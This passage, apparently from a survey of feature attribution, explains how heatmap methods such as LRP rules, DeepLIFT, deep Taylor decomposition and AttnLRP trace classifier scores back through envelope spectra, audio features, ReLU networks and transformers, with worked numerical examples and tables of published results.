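To find damage in a ball bearing, engineers examine the spectrum of the vibration's envelope instead of the ordinary vibration spectrum. Each time a ball hits a crack in the outer ring, the machine rings briefly at a high pitch. The envelope is a curve that follows the strength of this ringing, so its spectrum has a peak at the frequency of the hits, which engineers can calculate from the bearing's geometry and speed.

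The vibration signal can't be recovered from its envelope alone, because the envelope leaves out the phase. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, solve this by writing the signal as envelope × cos(phase) and holding the phase at its actual values. The signal is then linear in the envelope, and the envelope is linear in its spectrum, so the conversion from envelope spectrum to signal is again one extra linear layer.

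Because the method holds the phase fixed, it can't assign any contribution to the phase. If a network recognised a fault by the pitch of the ringing alone, the method would still assign the contributions to the envelope. It shows which envelope frequencies the score depends on, given the pitch.

Decker and colleagues trained three networks on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, then tested them on bearings with real damage, both at the original speed and at a slower one. For comparison, they built a simple classifier that applies a threshold to the envelope spectrum. The table gives the share of faults that each classifier detected.

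| Classifier | Artificial faults | Real faults | Real faults, slower speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% |
| Envelope threshold | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% |

The networks did almost equally well on the training data, but their attributions differed. On faults that the simple classifier could detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of its contributions at the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM. This matches their order on real faults, but three networks are too few to establish a rule, since the orders would match by chance one time in six. All three had lower shares on faults that the simple classifier missed, which suggests that they used other signs for those faults.

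### Features that discard information

An inverse transform is necessary only for tracing contributions to a representation that the model doesn't use. Tracing them back to the raw input follows the model's computation, so a feature can discard information and still be traceable if each step has a useful derivative.

The strength of a frequency is an example. For four samples, the strength of wave 1 is

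r₁ = ½ √((x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)²)

This feature is 1 for both (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so its value alone isn't enough to identify which signal produced it. The gradient times the input is (½, 0, ½, 0) for the first signal and (0, ½, 0, ½) for the second. These results differ because the calculation uses the actual samples. As *nnAudio 2* (2026) notes, the spectrogram tools in PyTorch and TensorFlow support automatic differentiation, so users don't have to derive such gradient formulas by hand.

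Cepstral coefficients, common in speech recognition, discard more. The program adds up the energy in S frequency bands, spaced to resemble human hearing, and takes logarithms. It then applies a cosine transform and keeps only the first few results. *Audios Don't Lie* (2024) gives the formula, where E_s is the energy in band s:

c_r = Σ log(E_s) · cos(πr(s + ½)/S)

Each step is differentiable, but the logarithm makes silence a poor baseline because log 0 is infinite. Adding a small constant to the energy avoids the error, but the size of the constant affects the result. When a band's energy rises from silence to 1, its logarithm increases by 13.8 with a constant of 10⁻⁶ and by 23.0 with 10⁻¹⁰. A recording of background noise is a better baseline.

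*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) produces explanations that people can hear. It selects parts of the full spectrogram, from which the classifier's features can be recomputed, and converts those parts back into sound using the original recording's phase. As in the bearing study, information missing from the features comes from the original input.

Differentiation fails for many texture statistics in medical imaging. According to the *Reference Manual of MEDiml* (2026), programs generally sort the brightness values into discrete grey levels first. They then compute statistics such as how often two levels occur side by side or how large the connected zones of one level are. If the levels are 25 units wide, changing a voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) from 110 to 115 doesn't affect these statistics. As with a hard threshold, integrated gradients therefore assigns zero attribution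 to every voxel.

Some of these statistics can still be divided without derivatives. The average squared difference between neighbouring grey levels is a sum over pairs of voxels, so each pair has its own term. Zone sizes are harder to divide because changing one voxel can join two zones or split one. *Exploring Strategies for Personalized Radiation Therapy Part I* (2025) points out that such a feature gives one value for the whole tumour and no information about location. One can spread its contribution evenly over the tumour, but the resulting map does not show which part mattered.

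In *Voxel‐wise supervised analysis of tumors with multimodal engineered features*, Escobar, Vauclin and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem by computing texture in a cube of 9 × 9 × 9 voxels around each voxel and averaging the results over the tumour. If the score is linear, it is then an exact sum of terms, one for each voxel's cube. They used this method to predict whether cancer would spread to the lungs in 51 patients with soft tissue tumours. The maps highlighted areas of high sugar uptake and areas of apparently dead tissue, both known signs of risk.

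The maps look more detailed than the evidence supports, because each cube in the PET scans is 27 mm wide. Shape features, such as elongation, have no value at a single voxel, so they don't appear on the map. The method also can't explain existing models that compute texture over the whole tumour, because the average of the local values generally differs from the whole-tumour value.

For such models, one can attribute the decision to whole regions. In *RadShap*, Captier, Orlhac and colleagues (2024) recomputed the features with different sets of a patient's tumours and calculated each tumour's Shapley value. They tested this on 1,000 artificial tasks in which a patient was positive if at least one tumour exceeded a threshold. In half the tasks, the method ranked such a tumour first for more than 94% of the positive patients that the model classified correctly. The method does not show which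 part of a tumour the evidence came from.

Other studies trace the decision only as far as the features. In *Beyond Gate Weights*, Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell (2026) split the score of a kidney tumour classifier exactly into a term from a neural image encoder, a term from the hand-designed features and a bias. Three attribution methods ranked the same zone-size statistic first within the hand-designed term, but the ranking doesn't show where in the tumour the relevant zones were.

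### Reliability on speech

An attribution may be unstable even when every step is differentiable. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained the same speech network nine times, changing only the random seed. They did this for three tasks: identifying the speaker, the speaker's gender, and the intent of a spoken command. The networks were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answer. They then measured how much the top 20% of inputs in one network's attribution overlapped with the top 20% in another's, where random rankings would overlap by about 20%.

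They tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that alter parts of the input. They applied these to the waveform, to a spectrogram through an inverse transform layer, and to the output of the network's first layers. Most overlaps were below 60%. Integrated gradients was usually the most consistent, but its overlap was below 50% on most tasks. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many random alterations, was often barely better than chance. Adding up the contributions afterwards over short frames or whole words didn't help.

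The exception was altering whole words at a time on the intent task, which gave much higher agreement. The larger units can't be the only reason, because summing fine-grained contributions over the same words didn't have this effect. The researchers suggest that intent depends on particular words, so removing one clearly changes the output. Clues to a speaker's identity or gender, by contrast, occur throughout a recording.

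The study assumes that networks trained on the same data rely on the same clues. But if several clues are equally good, two networks may use different ones, and their attributions could disagree yet both be right. The low agreement is still a reason for caution when drawing conclusions about speech in general from a single network's heatmap. The study also concentrated on time, so it provides less evidence about how stable frequency attributions are.

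Methods designed for speech may do better. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) studies how speech translation systems choose between masculine and feminine word forms. It divides the spectrogram into acoustically meaningful regions and randomly alters them to see which affect the choice. Hiding the most important 1–20% of the spectrogram reversed the choice in 37–47% of examples. These reversals confirm that the regions affected the output, but not that a retrained system would rely on the same ones.

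## Tracing contributions through convolutional and other ReLU networks

A convolutional network learns its features from data and may have dozens of layers, but most of those layers do the same thing. Each unit v applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the units u below it, with learned weights w and a bias b:

v = max(0, s), where s = Σ w·u + b

A convolution is a sum of this kind over a small patch, and so is average pooling. The main rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differ only in how they divide v's contribution among the terms w·u. A network with two inputs is enough to show the differences. At x = (2, 1), let

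h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) = 3

y = 2h₁ − h₂ = 3

Both ReLUs are active here, so near this input y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂. A small change in x₁ does not affect the score, because its effects through h₁ and h₂ cancel.

### The basic rule and the epsilon rule

The basic rule divides a unit's contribution in proportion to the signed terms:

share(u → v) = w·u / s

The score consists of 6 from h₁ and −3 from h₂. The terms of h₁ are 2 and 1, so x₁ gets 4 of the 6 and x₂ gets 2. The terms of h₂ are 4 and −1, so x₁ gets −4 and x₂ gets 1. The total attribution is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, which matches the formula y = 3x₂.

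If the unit has a bias, s includes it, and the bias keeps the share b/s. Bach and colleagues note that the inputs then receive only the fraction 1 − b/s of the unit's contribution. A positive bias therefore reduces the total passed down, while a negative one increases it. For example, if the terms add up to 3 and the bias is −1, a unit with a contribution of 2 passes down 3. Redistributing the bias's share among the inputs restores the total, but then two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions, as an earlier example showed.

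When terms nearly cancel, the basic rule produces large opposing contributions. The epsilon rule, which is the stabilised rule already used for Fisher vectors, reduces them:

share(u → v) = w·u / (s + ε) if s ≥ 0, and w·u / (s − ε) if s < 0

With ε = 1, each step in the example passes on three quarters of the score it receives, because all three sums are 3. The attribution is (0, 1.69), and the stabiliser absorbs the other 1.31. Ten such steps would leave less than 6% of the score. The pattern of the heatmap doesn't change here, because every unit loses the same fraction. In a real network the units have different sums, so the rule removes a larger fraction from the weakly active ones.

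### The alpha-beta rule

Bach and colleagues also proposed treating the positive and negative terms separately. Let s⁺ be the total of the positive terms and s⁻ the total size of the negative ones, with the bias counted on whichever side it falls. Then

share(u → v) = α·w·u / s⁺ if the term is positive, and −β·|w·u| / s⁻ if it is negative

with α − β = 1. The two groups can't cancel each other, so neither denominator is small unless all the terms in that group are. The bias still keeps its share of its own group.

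Papers write this constraint in two ways. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses α − β = 1, as above. The original formula, from Bach and colleagues, has a plus sign in front of β and requires α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 in the newer notation becomes α = 2, β = −1 in theirs. Using β = 1 in the original formula would count evidence against the category as evidence for it.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative terms. In the example, the only positive term of y is 2h₁, so h₁ gets all 3 units of credit and passes 2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. x₁ therefore gets two thirds of the credit, although y doesn't depend on x₁ near this input. The effect of x₁ through h₂ cancels its effect through h₁, but the rule discards h₂ at the first step.

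With α = 2 and β = 1, the formula gives (2, 7), which adds up to 9 instead of 3. h₁ has no negative terms, so nothing offsets the doubled contribution that its positive terms receive. A program has to treat such units separately. If it uses α = 1 for them, the result is (−2, 5), which adds up to 3.

| Rule | Terms that nearly cancel | Evidence against | Attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
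| Basic | Large opposing contributions | Keeps its sign | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | Stabiliser absorbs most of the contribution | Keeps its sign | (0, 1.69) | 1.69 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1, corrected | No special effect | Weighted by β | (−2, 5) | 3 |
| Positive-only | No special effect | Ignored | (2, 1) | 3 |

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) compares these rules with multiplying the gradient by the input. It reports that positive-only propagation sets negative contributions to zero, while the alpha-beta rule, when weighted toward positive terms, stretches positive contributions and compresses negative ones. In the example, the positive-only rule also raises x₁ from 0 to 2.

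Leaving out negative evidence matters because images can contain it. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative contributions from a handwritten digit, the target class's score rose, so those pixels had counted against that class.

### The basic rule and the gradient

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives every unit u the contribution

C(u) = u · ∂y/∂u

The proof starts at the score, where the formula holds because ∂y/∂y = 1. Now suppose that it holds for every unit v that u feeds. If v is active, then s = v, and v passes to u

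(w·u/v) · C(v) = (w·u/v) · v · ∂y/∂v = u · w · ∂y/∂v

If v is inactive, its value and contribution are zero, so it passes nothing down. Summing over the active units v gives C(u) = u · Σ w · ∂y/∂v. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂y/∂u. Repeating this step for each layer down to the raw input gives C(xᵢ) = xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ.

The proof still works with biases if the denominator includes each bias and the bias keeps its share of the contribution. The inputs' contributions then no longer add up to the score. The proof also shows why small denominators don't produce infinite values in a ReLU network. A unit's contribution shrinks along with its value, so the ratio of contribution to value stays equal to the gradient.

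Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result if the network has no biases. Halving the input then halves every unit's activation and leaves the same units active, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

For other activation functions φ, Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule with a negligible ε is still the input times a modified gradient. This gradient is computed by ordinary backpropagation, except that φ(s)/s replaces the slope φ′(s) at each unit. For a ReLU the two are equal. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and s. For the sigmoid, the ratio becomes very large near s = 0 because the function is 0.5 there. At s = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. On handwritten digits, the rule concentrated the attribution for a sigmoid network on a few pixels.

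### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method that passes differences from a baseline down the layers, fits the same scheme. One runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records every unit's value in both runs. If u′ is the value of u in the baseline run, the rescale rule is

share(u → v) = w·(u − u′) / Σ w·(u − u′)

The method divides y − y′, starting at the output. Biases cancel because they are the same in both runs. Ancona and colleagues showed that this is also equivalent to computing a modified gradient, in which the slope (φ(s) − φ(s′))/(s − s′) replaces the derivative at each unit, and multiplying it by x − x′.

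The rescale rule helps with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) from an earlier section, whose gradient at x = 2 is zero. Between the baseline x = 0 and x = 2, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the rescale slope is ½. The contribution of x is 2 · ½ = 1, the same as with integrated gradients.

In tests on image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to integrated gradients and took much less computation. It failed for networks that multiply units together, such as LSTMs. Their example is max(0, x₁ − 1) · max(0, x₂) with an all-zero baseline. At (2, 1) the product is 1, but the modified gradient assigns a contribution of 1 to each input, for a total of 2.

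### Why the rule changes with depth

The basic rule describes the network exactly around the input, but people generally don't use it in every layer because the gradient of a deep network is noisy. The gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images, even where the score hardly changes. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods often gave pixels the wrong sign and produced grainy heatmaps.

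Ignoring some or all of the negative terms makes heatmaps smoother, but it also discards what separates one class from another. A dog and a wolf share most of their positive evidence, so the weights against each class matter most near the output. If every layer uses the positive-only rule, the heatmap may hardly change for a different class. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) describes a common compromise, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues introduced in 2020. It uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers below. This restored the differences between classes, but if the last convolutional layer is a grid of 8 × 8 positions, the upper layers can only brighten or dim each of the 64 areas, and the pattern inside an area stays much the same.

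The gamma rule offers a gradual choice. It gives positive weights extra influence before dividing:

share(u → v) = u·(w + γw⁺) / Σ u·(w + γw⁺), where w⁺ = max(0, w)

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, makes explanations more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values.

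In the small network, the gamma rule can help or go too far, depending on γ. The score is 2 with x₁ at zero and 0 with x₂ at zero, so the Shapley value for a baseline of (0, 0) is (0.5, 2.5). Setting x₁ to zero therefore matters somewhat, but the basic rule gives (0, 3) because it reflects only small changes. The gamma rule gives (0.43, 2.57) for γ = 0.1, which is closer to the Shapley value, but (1.52, 1.48) for γ = 1, which is further from it than the basic rule's result.

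The first layer needs a rule of its own, because its inputs are pixels. A pixel with the value zero gets nothing from any of the rules so far, but a blank area can be evidence. Bach and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 1, which is recognisable partly because it lacks the bar that would make it a 7. For pixels that range from l to h, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, divide the contribution in proportion to

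w·(x − l) if w is positive, and w·(x − h) if w is negative

Both quantities are never negative. A dark pixel gets credit if the unit would have been weaker with a bright one in its place.

The best combination also depends on the model. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while the positive-only rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. For convolutional networks that classify text, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) recommends the epsilon rule with a small ε, which keeps negative evidence. These recommendations come from experience with particular networks, so a new architecture needs its own tests.

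### Normalisation layers and skip connections

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation, which in a trained network multiplies each unit by a constant and adds another. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) passes contributions through these layers unchanged. This conserves the total but gives the added constant's share to the unit. If the layer computes 2u + 3 and u = −1, the result is 1, and u gets full positive credit for it, although u lowered the value from 3. The alternative is to merge the layer into the weights and bias of the convolution before it, and then apply one of the ordinary rules.

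Some older networks use local normalisation, which divides a unit by a measure of its neighbours' activity. Montavon and colleagues bypass such layers, so the trace ignores how neighbours weaken a unit. Bach and colleagues suggest approximating the layer with a Taylor expansion instead.

A skip connection adds a block's input u to its output F(u), giving v = u + F(u), so the basic rule for sums applies. If v = 5 consists of 4 from the skip connection and 1 from the block, the two paths get 80% and 20% of v's contribution. Giving both paths the full contribution would double the total at each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), whose contributions are only relative, rescales each path so that its total is the same at both ends of the block. Without this step, the heatmaps contained artefacts.

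Writing such rules by hand for every architecture takes a lot of work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP to the computation graph that programs such as PyTorch already build to calculate gradients. Each node in that graph is one operation, so the rules are written for each type of operation instead of each type of layer.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules mostly because the rules conserved the total and produced sensible heatmaps. Montavon and colleagues wanted to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. They started with the Taylor expansion already used for kernel classifiers, which expands the score around a root point, where the score is zero.

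For a whole network, a good root point is hard to find. The search is slow and may fail, and Bach and colleagues warn that it can end at an image that looks identical to the original. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one unit at a time. A single ReLU unit is easy, because one can start at its inputs and move in some direction d until the sum s reaches zero. The expansion at that point gives input i the share

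wᵢdᵢ / Σ wⱼdⱼ

Different directions produce different rules. The table divides the value h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 3 at the input (2, 1).

| Direction | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | Basic |
| Reduce only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | Positive-only |
| Shortest path to a root | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | Squared weights |
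| Towards the least favourable values between 0 and 4 | (1.14, 2.29) | 1.71 | 1.29 | Pixel range |

To choose among them, Montavon and colleagues require that contributions are never negative and that the root point is a possible input. The first requirement assumes that the image contains no evidence against the category. They recommend the squared-weights rule for inputs that can take any value, the positive-only rule for the outputs of other ReLUs, and the range rule for pixels. They acknowledge that conservation and positivity aren't enough to determine the contributions, since giving the entire score to the first pixel satisfies both.

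Applying the method to deeper networks takes a further assumption, because a hidden unit's contribution depends on the layers above it as well as on its own value. Montavon and colleagues assume that this contribution is the unit's value times a roughly constant positive factor, which lets them apply the single-unit result again. This version needs no extra training, but it requires the positive-only rule in every layer except the first.

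The researchers tested the method on a network that had to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distractor digit from 4 to 9. The contributions added up to the score, whereas an ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network left out a large part of it. On photographs, the heatmaps for CaffeNet and GoogleNet covered whole objects, such as both frogs in one picture, and largely ignored the background. The researchers judged these heatmaps by eye, so the results show that the heatmaps look reasonable but are weaker evidence that they match the network's computation.

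### Objections to the theory

Sixt and Landgraf argue that deep Taylor decomposition can't justify the rules. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and the score is linear within each one. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer doesn't enlarge the set of valid root points.

The small network illustrates their point. In the region around (2, 1), the gradient is (0, 3), so every valid expansion of y gives x₁ a contribution of zero. The positive-only rule gives it 2 because it assigns all of y to h₁ and treats the resulting factor, y/h₁ = 2 − h₂/h₁, as constant. The factor equals 1 at the input, but when x₁ rises, it falls by exactly enough to cancel the increase in h₁.

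To see how often root points fall outside the region, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three layers of ten units and random weights, and tried 1,000 random inputs. With the gamma rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% had the same output as the input, so they couldn't explain that output. None of the rules they tested reached 100% for matching gradients. One untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but these percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in deeper networks, which can have far more regions.

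Their other main objection is that the root points can be chosen too freely. They prove that if the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference from the root, plus the contribution at the root itself. If the root points move with the input, the formula also depends on how they move, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any attribution. The theory doesn't restrict this movement, so it can justify a good heatmap and a bad one equally well. Switching to smooth activation functions doesn't solve the problem, because each layer then adds a higher derivative.

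These arguments refute the claim that the theory makes the heatmaps trustworthy, but they don't show that the rules are useless, since a rule can pass tests without a derivation. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) still builds on deep Taylor decomposition, but presents the root point and the treatment of the bias as design choices, which is largely consistent with Sixt and Landgraf's point that the user makes these choices.

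### Attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives both the gradient and the whole alpha-beta family of rules from games between two players. It builds on a result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who showed that a ReLU network's output equals the value of such a game. By comparison, the modified gradients of Ancona and colleagues don't include the alpha-beta rule, and deep Taylor decomposition covers only its positive-only case.

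Play starts at the score and moves down one layer at a time. At each unit, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues to one of the units below. The turn passes to the opponent when play follows a negative weight. An input's attribution is how often play reaches it on the first player's turn minus how often play reaches it on the second player's turn.

In the game for the gradient, how much a path counts is found by multiplying the sizes of its weights. In the small network, the path to x₁ through h₁ counts 2 · 1 = 2 for the first player, and the path through h₂ counts 1 · 2 = 2 for the second. The difference is zero, as it should be, but the two totals show that x₁ has strong effects that cancel. The paths to x₂ count 2 + 1 = 3, both for the first player, because the path through h₂ has two negative weights and the turn changes twice.

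In the game for the alpha-beta rule, each move is random, with a probability proportional to the size of its term w·u among the terms of the same sign. α and β weight the positive and negative moves, and ε becomes an option to leave the game. A temperature setting controls how random the moves are. At a temperature of 1, the game reproduces the alpha-beta rule exactly, and lower temperatures concentrate the moves on the largest terms.

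The researchers built new methods from this setting and several others, and compared them with existing methods on 565 photographs with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The table shows how much of the attribution fell on the object, where 1 is best.

| Network | New method | Best LRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.685 | 0.613 (epsilon) |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional with skip connections) | 0.719 | 0.711 (gamma) |
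| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.711 | 0.644 (gamma) |

The improvement came from tuning the new settings. On the transformer, the untuned game that reproduces the alpha-beta rule reached only 0.509. The researchers searched 2,021 configurations across all methods on separate validation images and chose the ones in the table by how well they located objects. Without further adjustment, the tuned transformer settings also beat the best existing method on a second photograph collection, 0.459 to 0.413.

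The network may use the background, so a method can locate the object without explaining the network. When the researchers altered the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the score, established LRP rules did better than the new method on all three networks.

They also measured how much the paths of play differ between two networks. When they replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output, this distance rose sharply at the first layer, even though some heatmaps kept much of their structure. Adding the paths up into a heatmap therefore discards information. Across images, path similarity and heatmap similarity were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

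The games describe the existing rules exactly but don't show which one to use. According to the paper, a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play, so anyone explaining a classifier this way still has to choose α, β and the temperature.

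## Tracing contributions through transformers

The rules for ReLU networks assume that a layer's weights are the same for every input. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and many image classifiers, computes some of its weights from the input. It also divides the values of units by quantities computed from those same values. Both operations break conservation. The two main remedies differ in whether they assign any contribution to the computation of the weights.

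### Attention and normalisation

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and square patches in an image. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes through a stack of blocks. A block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small multilayer network (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each has a skip connection around it.

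The attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from every token by weighted sums. To update one token, it compares that token's query with all the keys, turns the matches m into weights p with the softmax function, just as a classifier turns logits into probabilities, and averages the values:

mᵢ = query · keyᵢ / √d

output = Σ pᵢ · valueᵢ

Here d is the length of a key.

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in each token's vector at a similar scale. It subtracts the vector's mean from every entry, then divides the result by √(variance + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

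### How the totals go wrong

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic LRP rule equals gradient times input, and the contributions add up to the score because doubling the input doubles every unit. Attention breaks this property because it multiplies attention weights by values, and queries by keys. For a product f = ab with a = 2 and b = 3, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, which totals 12 for a score of 6.

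Normalisation has the opposite problem, because doubling a token's vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the contributions add up to almost nothing. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that normalisation passes back only the fraction ε/(variance + ε) of the total contribution. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is 0.001%.

Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1), and it still does after a small change to either entry. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient-based attribution gives neither entry any credit. In longer vectors, individual entries still get credit, so the heatmap can look normal even though the positive and negative contributions sum to zero.

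Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the contributions with the score in two trained transformers. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the sums of contributions computed with gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

One remedy is to run the model once, record the attention weights and the normalisation's divisors, and treat both as constants during the explanation. The attention output is then a weighted sum of the values, and each normalised entry is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so the basic rule applies to both. For the vector (3, 1), the first normalised entry is ½ · 3 − ½ · 1 = 1, so the 3 contributes 1.5 and the 1 contributes −0.5.

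This requires very little new code. The program marks the recorded quantities as constants (using the `detach` function in PyTorch) and computes gradient times input on the modified network.

Suppose an attention layer has two tokens, and the score is its output for token 2. Real queries, keys and values are vectors, but here each is a single number, so d = 1. Token 2's query is 1, the keys are 1.1 and 0, and the values are 4 and 8. The matches are 1.1 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 8 = 5.

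Holding the attention weights fixed assigns 3 to token 1 and 2 to token 2, which add up to the output of 5. It assigns nothing to the query or token 1's key, although both affected the result. If either were zero, the weights would be equal and the output would be 6. This attribution therefore doesn't show that directing attention towards token 1 lowered the output by 1.

Ali and colleagues tested the method by starting from an empty input and adding the real tokens in order of their contributions. The table gives the average probability of the correct class across these steps, so higher is better. IMDB and SST-2 are collections of film reviews, and the digits are images cut into small regions.

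| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.324 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.942 |
| Only attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| Only normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.948 |

Nearly all the improvement came from normalisation. Fixing only the attention weights made the result on IMDB slightly worse.

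### Passing contributions through the softmax

AttnLRP, the method that Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced, also gives credit to queries and keys. At a product, it gives half the contribution to each factor. This is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero, and it avoids the double counting. For the softmax it uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input, which gives each match the contribution

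C(mᵢ) = mᵢ · (C(pᵢ) − pᵢ · Σ C(pₖ))

In the example, the values get half of 3 and half of 2, or 1.5 and 1. The attention weights get the other halves, 2.5 in total. The match for token 1 then gets 1.1 · (1.5 − 0.75 · 2.5) ≈ −0.4, and the match for token 2 gets nothing because that match is zero. Since a match is the product of a query and a key, the −0.4 is split equally between them, with −0.2 going to token 1's key and −0.2 to token 2's query.

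| Method | Values | Token 1's key | Token 2's query | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and 2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Attention fixed | 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 and 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

AttnLRP gets the sign of the key and the query right, but its contributions add up to only 2.1. The other 2.9 belongs to the constant part of the Taylor expansion. The softmax would output equal weights even if all matches were zero, and no token is responsible for that. Achtibat and colleagues treat this part like a bias that absorbs some of the contribution. Counting the bias as an extra unit restores the total, but the tokens' shares still add up to less than the score.

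Another weakness of the softmax rule, shared with gradient times input, is that the tokens' contributions can change when the output doesn't. Adding 1 to both keys raises both matches by 1 and leaves the attention weights and the output the same, but the contributions change from 1.3 and 0.8 to 1.1 and 1.0.

So the example doesn't show which method is better. Fixing the attention weights measures only what the tokens contributed given where the model attended. That is enough for many purposes, but it could miss a word whose main role is to direct attention to other words.

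### Attention weights are not an attribution

A token's contribution depends on its value as well as its attention weight, so the weights alone don't measure contributions, even though they are positive and add up to 1 over the tokens. In the example, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, while the contributions through the values are 3 and 2. If token 1's value were −4, its weight would still be 0.75, but it would contribute −3.

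Attention weights are also the same whichever class is being explained, and they leave out the MLPs. In deeper layers they don't correspond to single words, because each position already holds a mixture of several tokens. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, gave this mixing as their reason for using LRP instead of attention weights to find which past values drive a forecast.

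Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, which is meant to account for the mixing of information between tokens. In tests by Ali and colleagues, it scored 0.738 on IMDB and 0.713 on SST-2, closer to a random order than to gradient times input. On digits it scored 0.358, barely above random.

### Image transformers

An image transformer typically cuts a photograph into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and the patch borders often show up as a grid in pixel-level heatmaps. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) extends the fixed-attention approach to remove this grid. The paper writes each layer as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input, plus a bias. The gradient then consists of the matrix itself and a second term for how the matrix would change if the input did. DAVE drops the second term for attention, normalisation and activation functions.

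DAVE then repeats the calculation on many slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of the picture, reverses the shift and rotation in each result, averages the results and multiplies the average by the original pixels. The averaging tends to remove anything tied to the patch grid instead of the picture. In an example with a 5° rotation and a small shift, DAVE's heatmap moved with the object, whereas AttnLRP highlighted different features.

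The averaged result describes the model's behaviour on a neighbourhood of images, so the contributions may no longer add up to the score for the original image. Wróbel and colleagues also acknowledge that the patterns they suppress contribute to the model's behaviour, so a cleaner heatmap may be a less complete account of the computation.

*Playing the Network Backward* also tested other methods on the image transformer ViT-B/16, with the same 565 photographs and with settings again chosen for locating objects. The deletion column shows the class score as the highest-ranked 20% of the image is removed, so lower is better. The next column shows the share of the attribution that falls on the object.

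| Method | Deletion | Share on object | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.08 | 0.411 | 0.02 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 7.62 | 0.533 | 0.03 |
| KernelSHAP (sampled Shapley values) | 7.50 | 0.565 | 6.71 |
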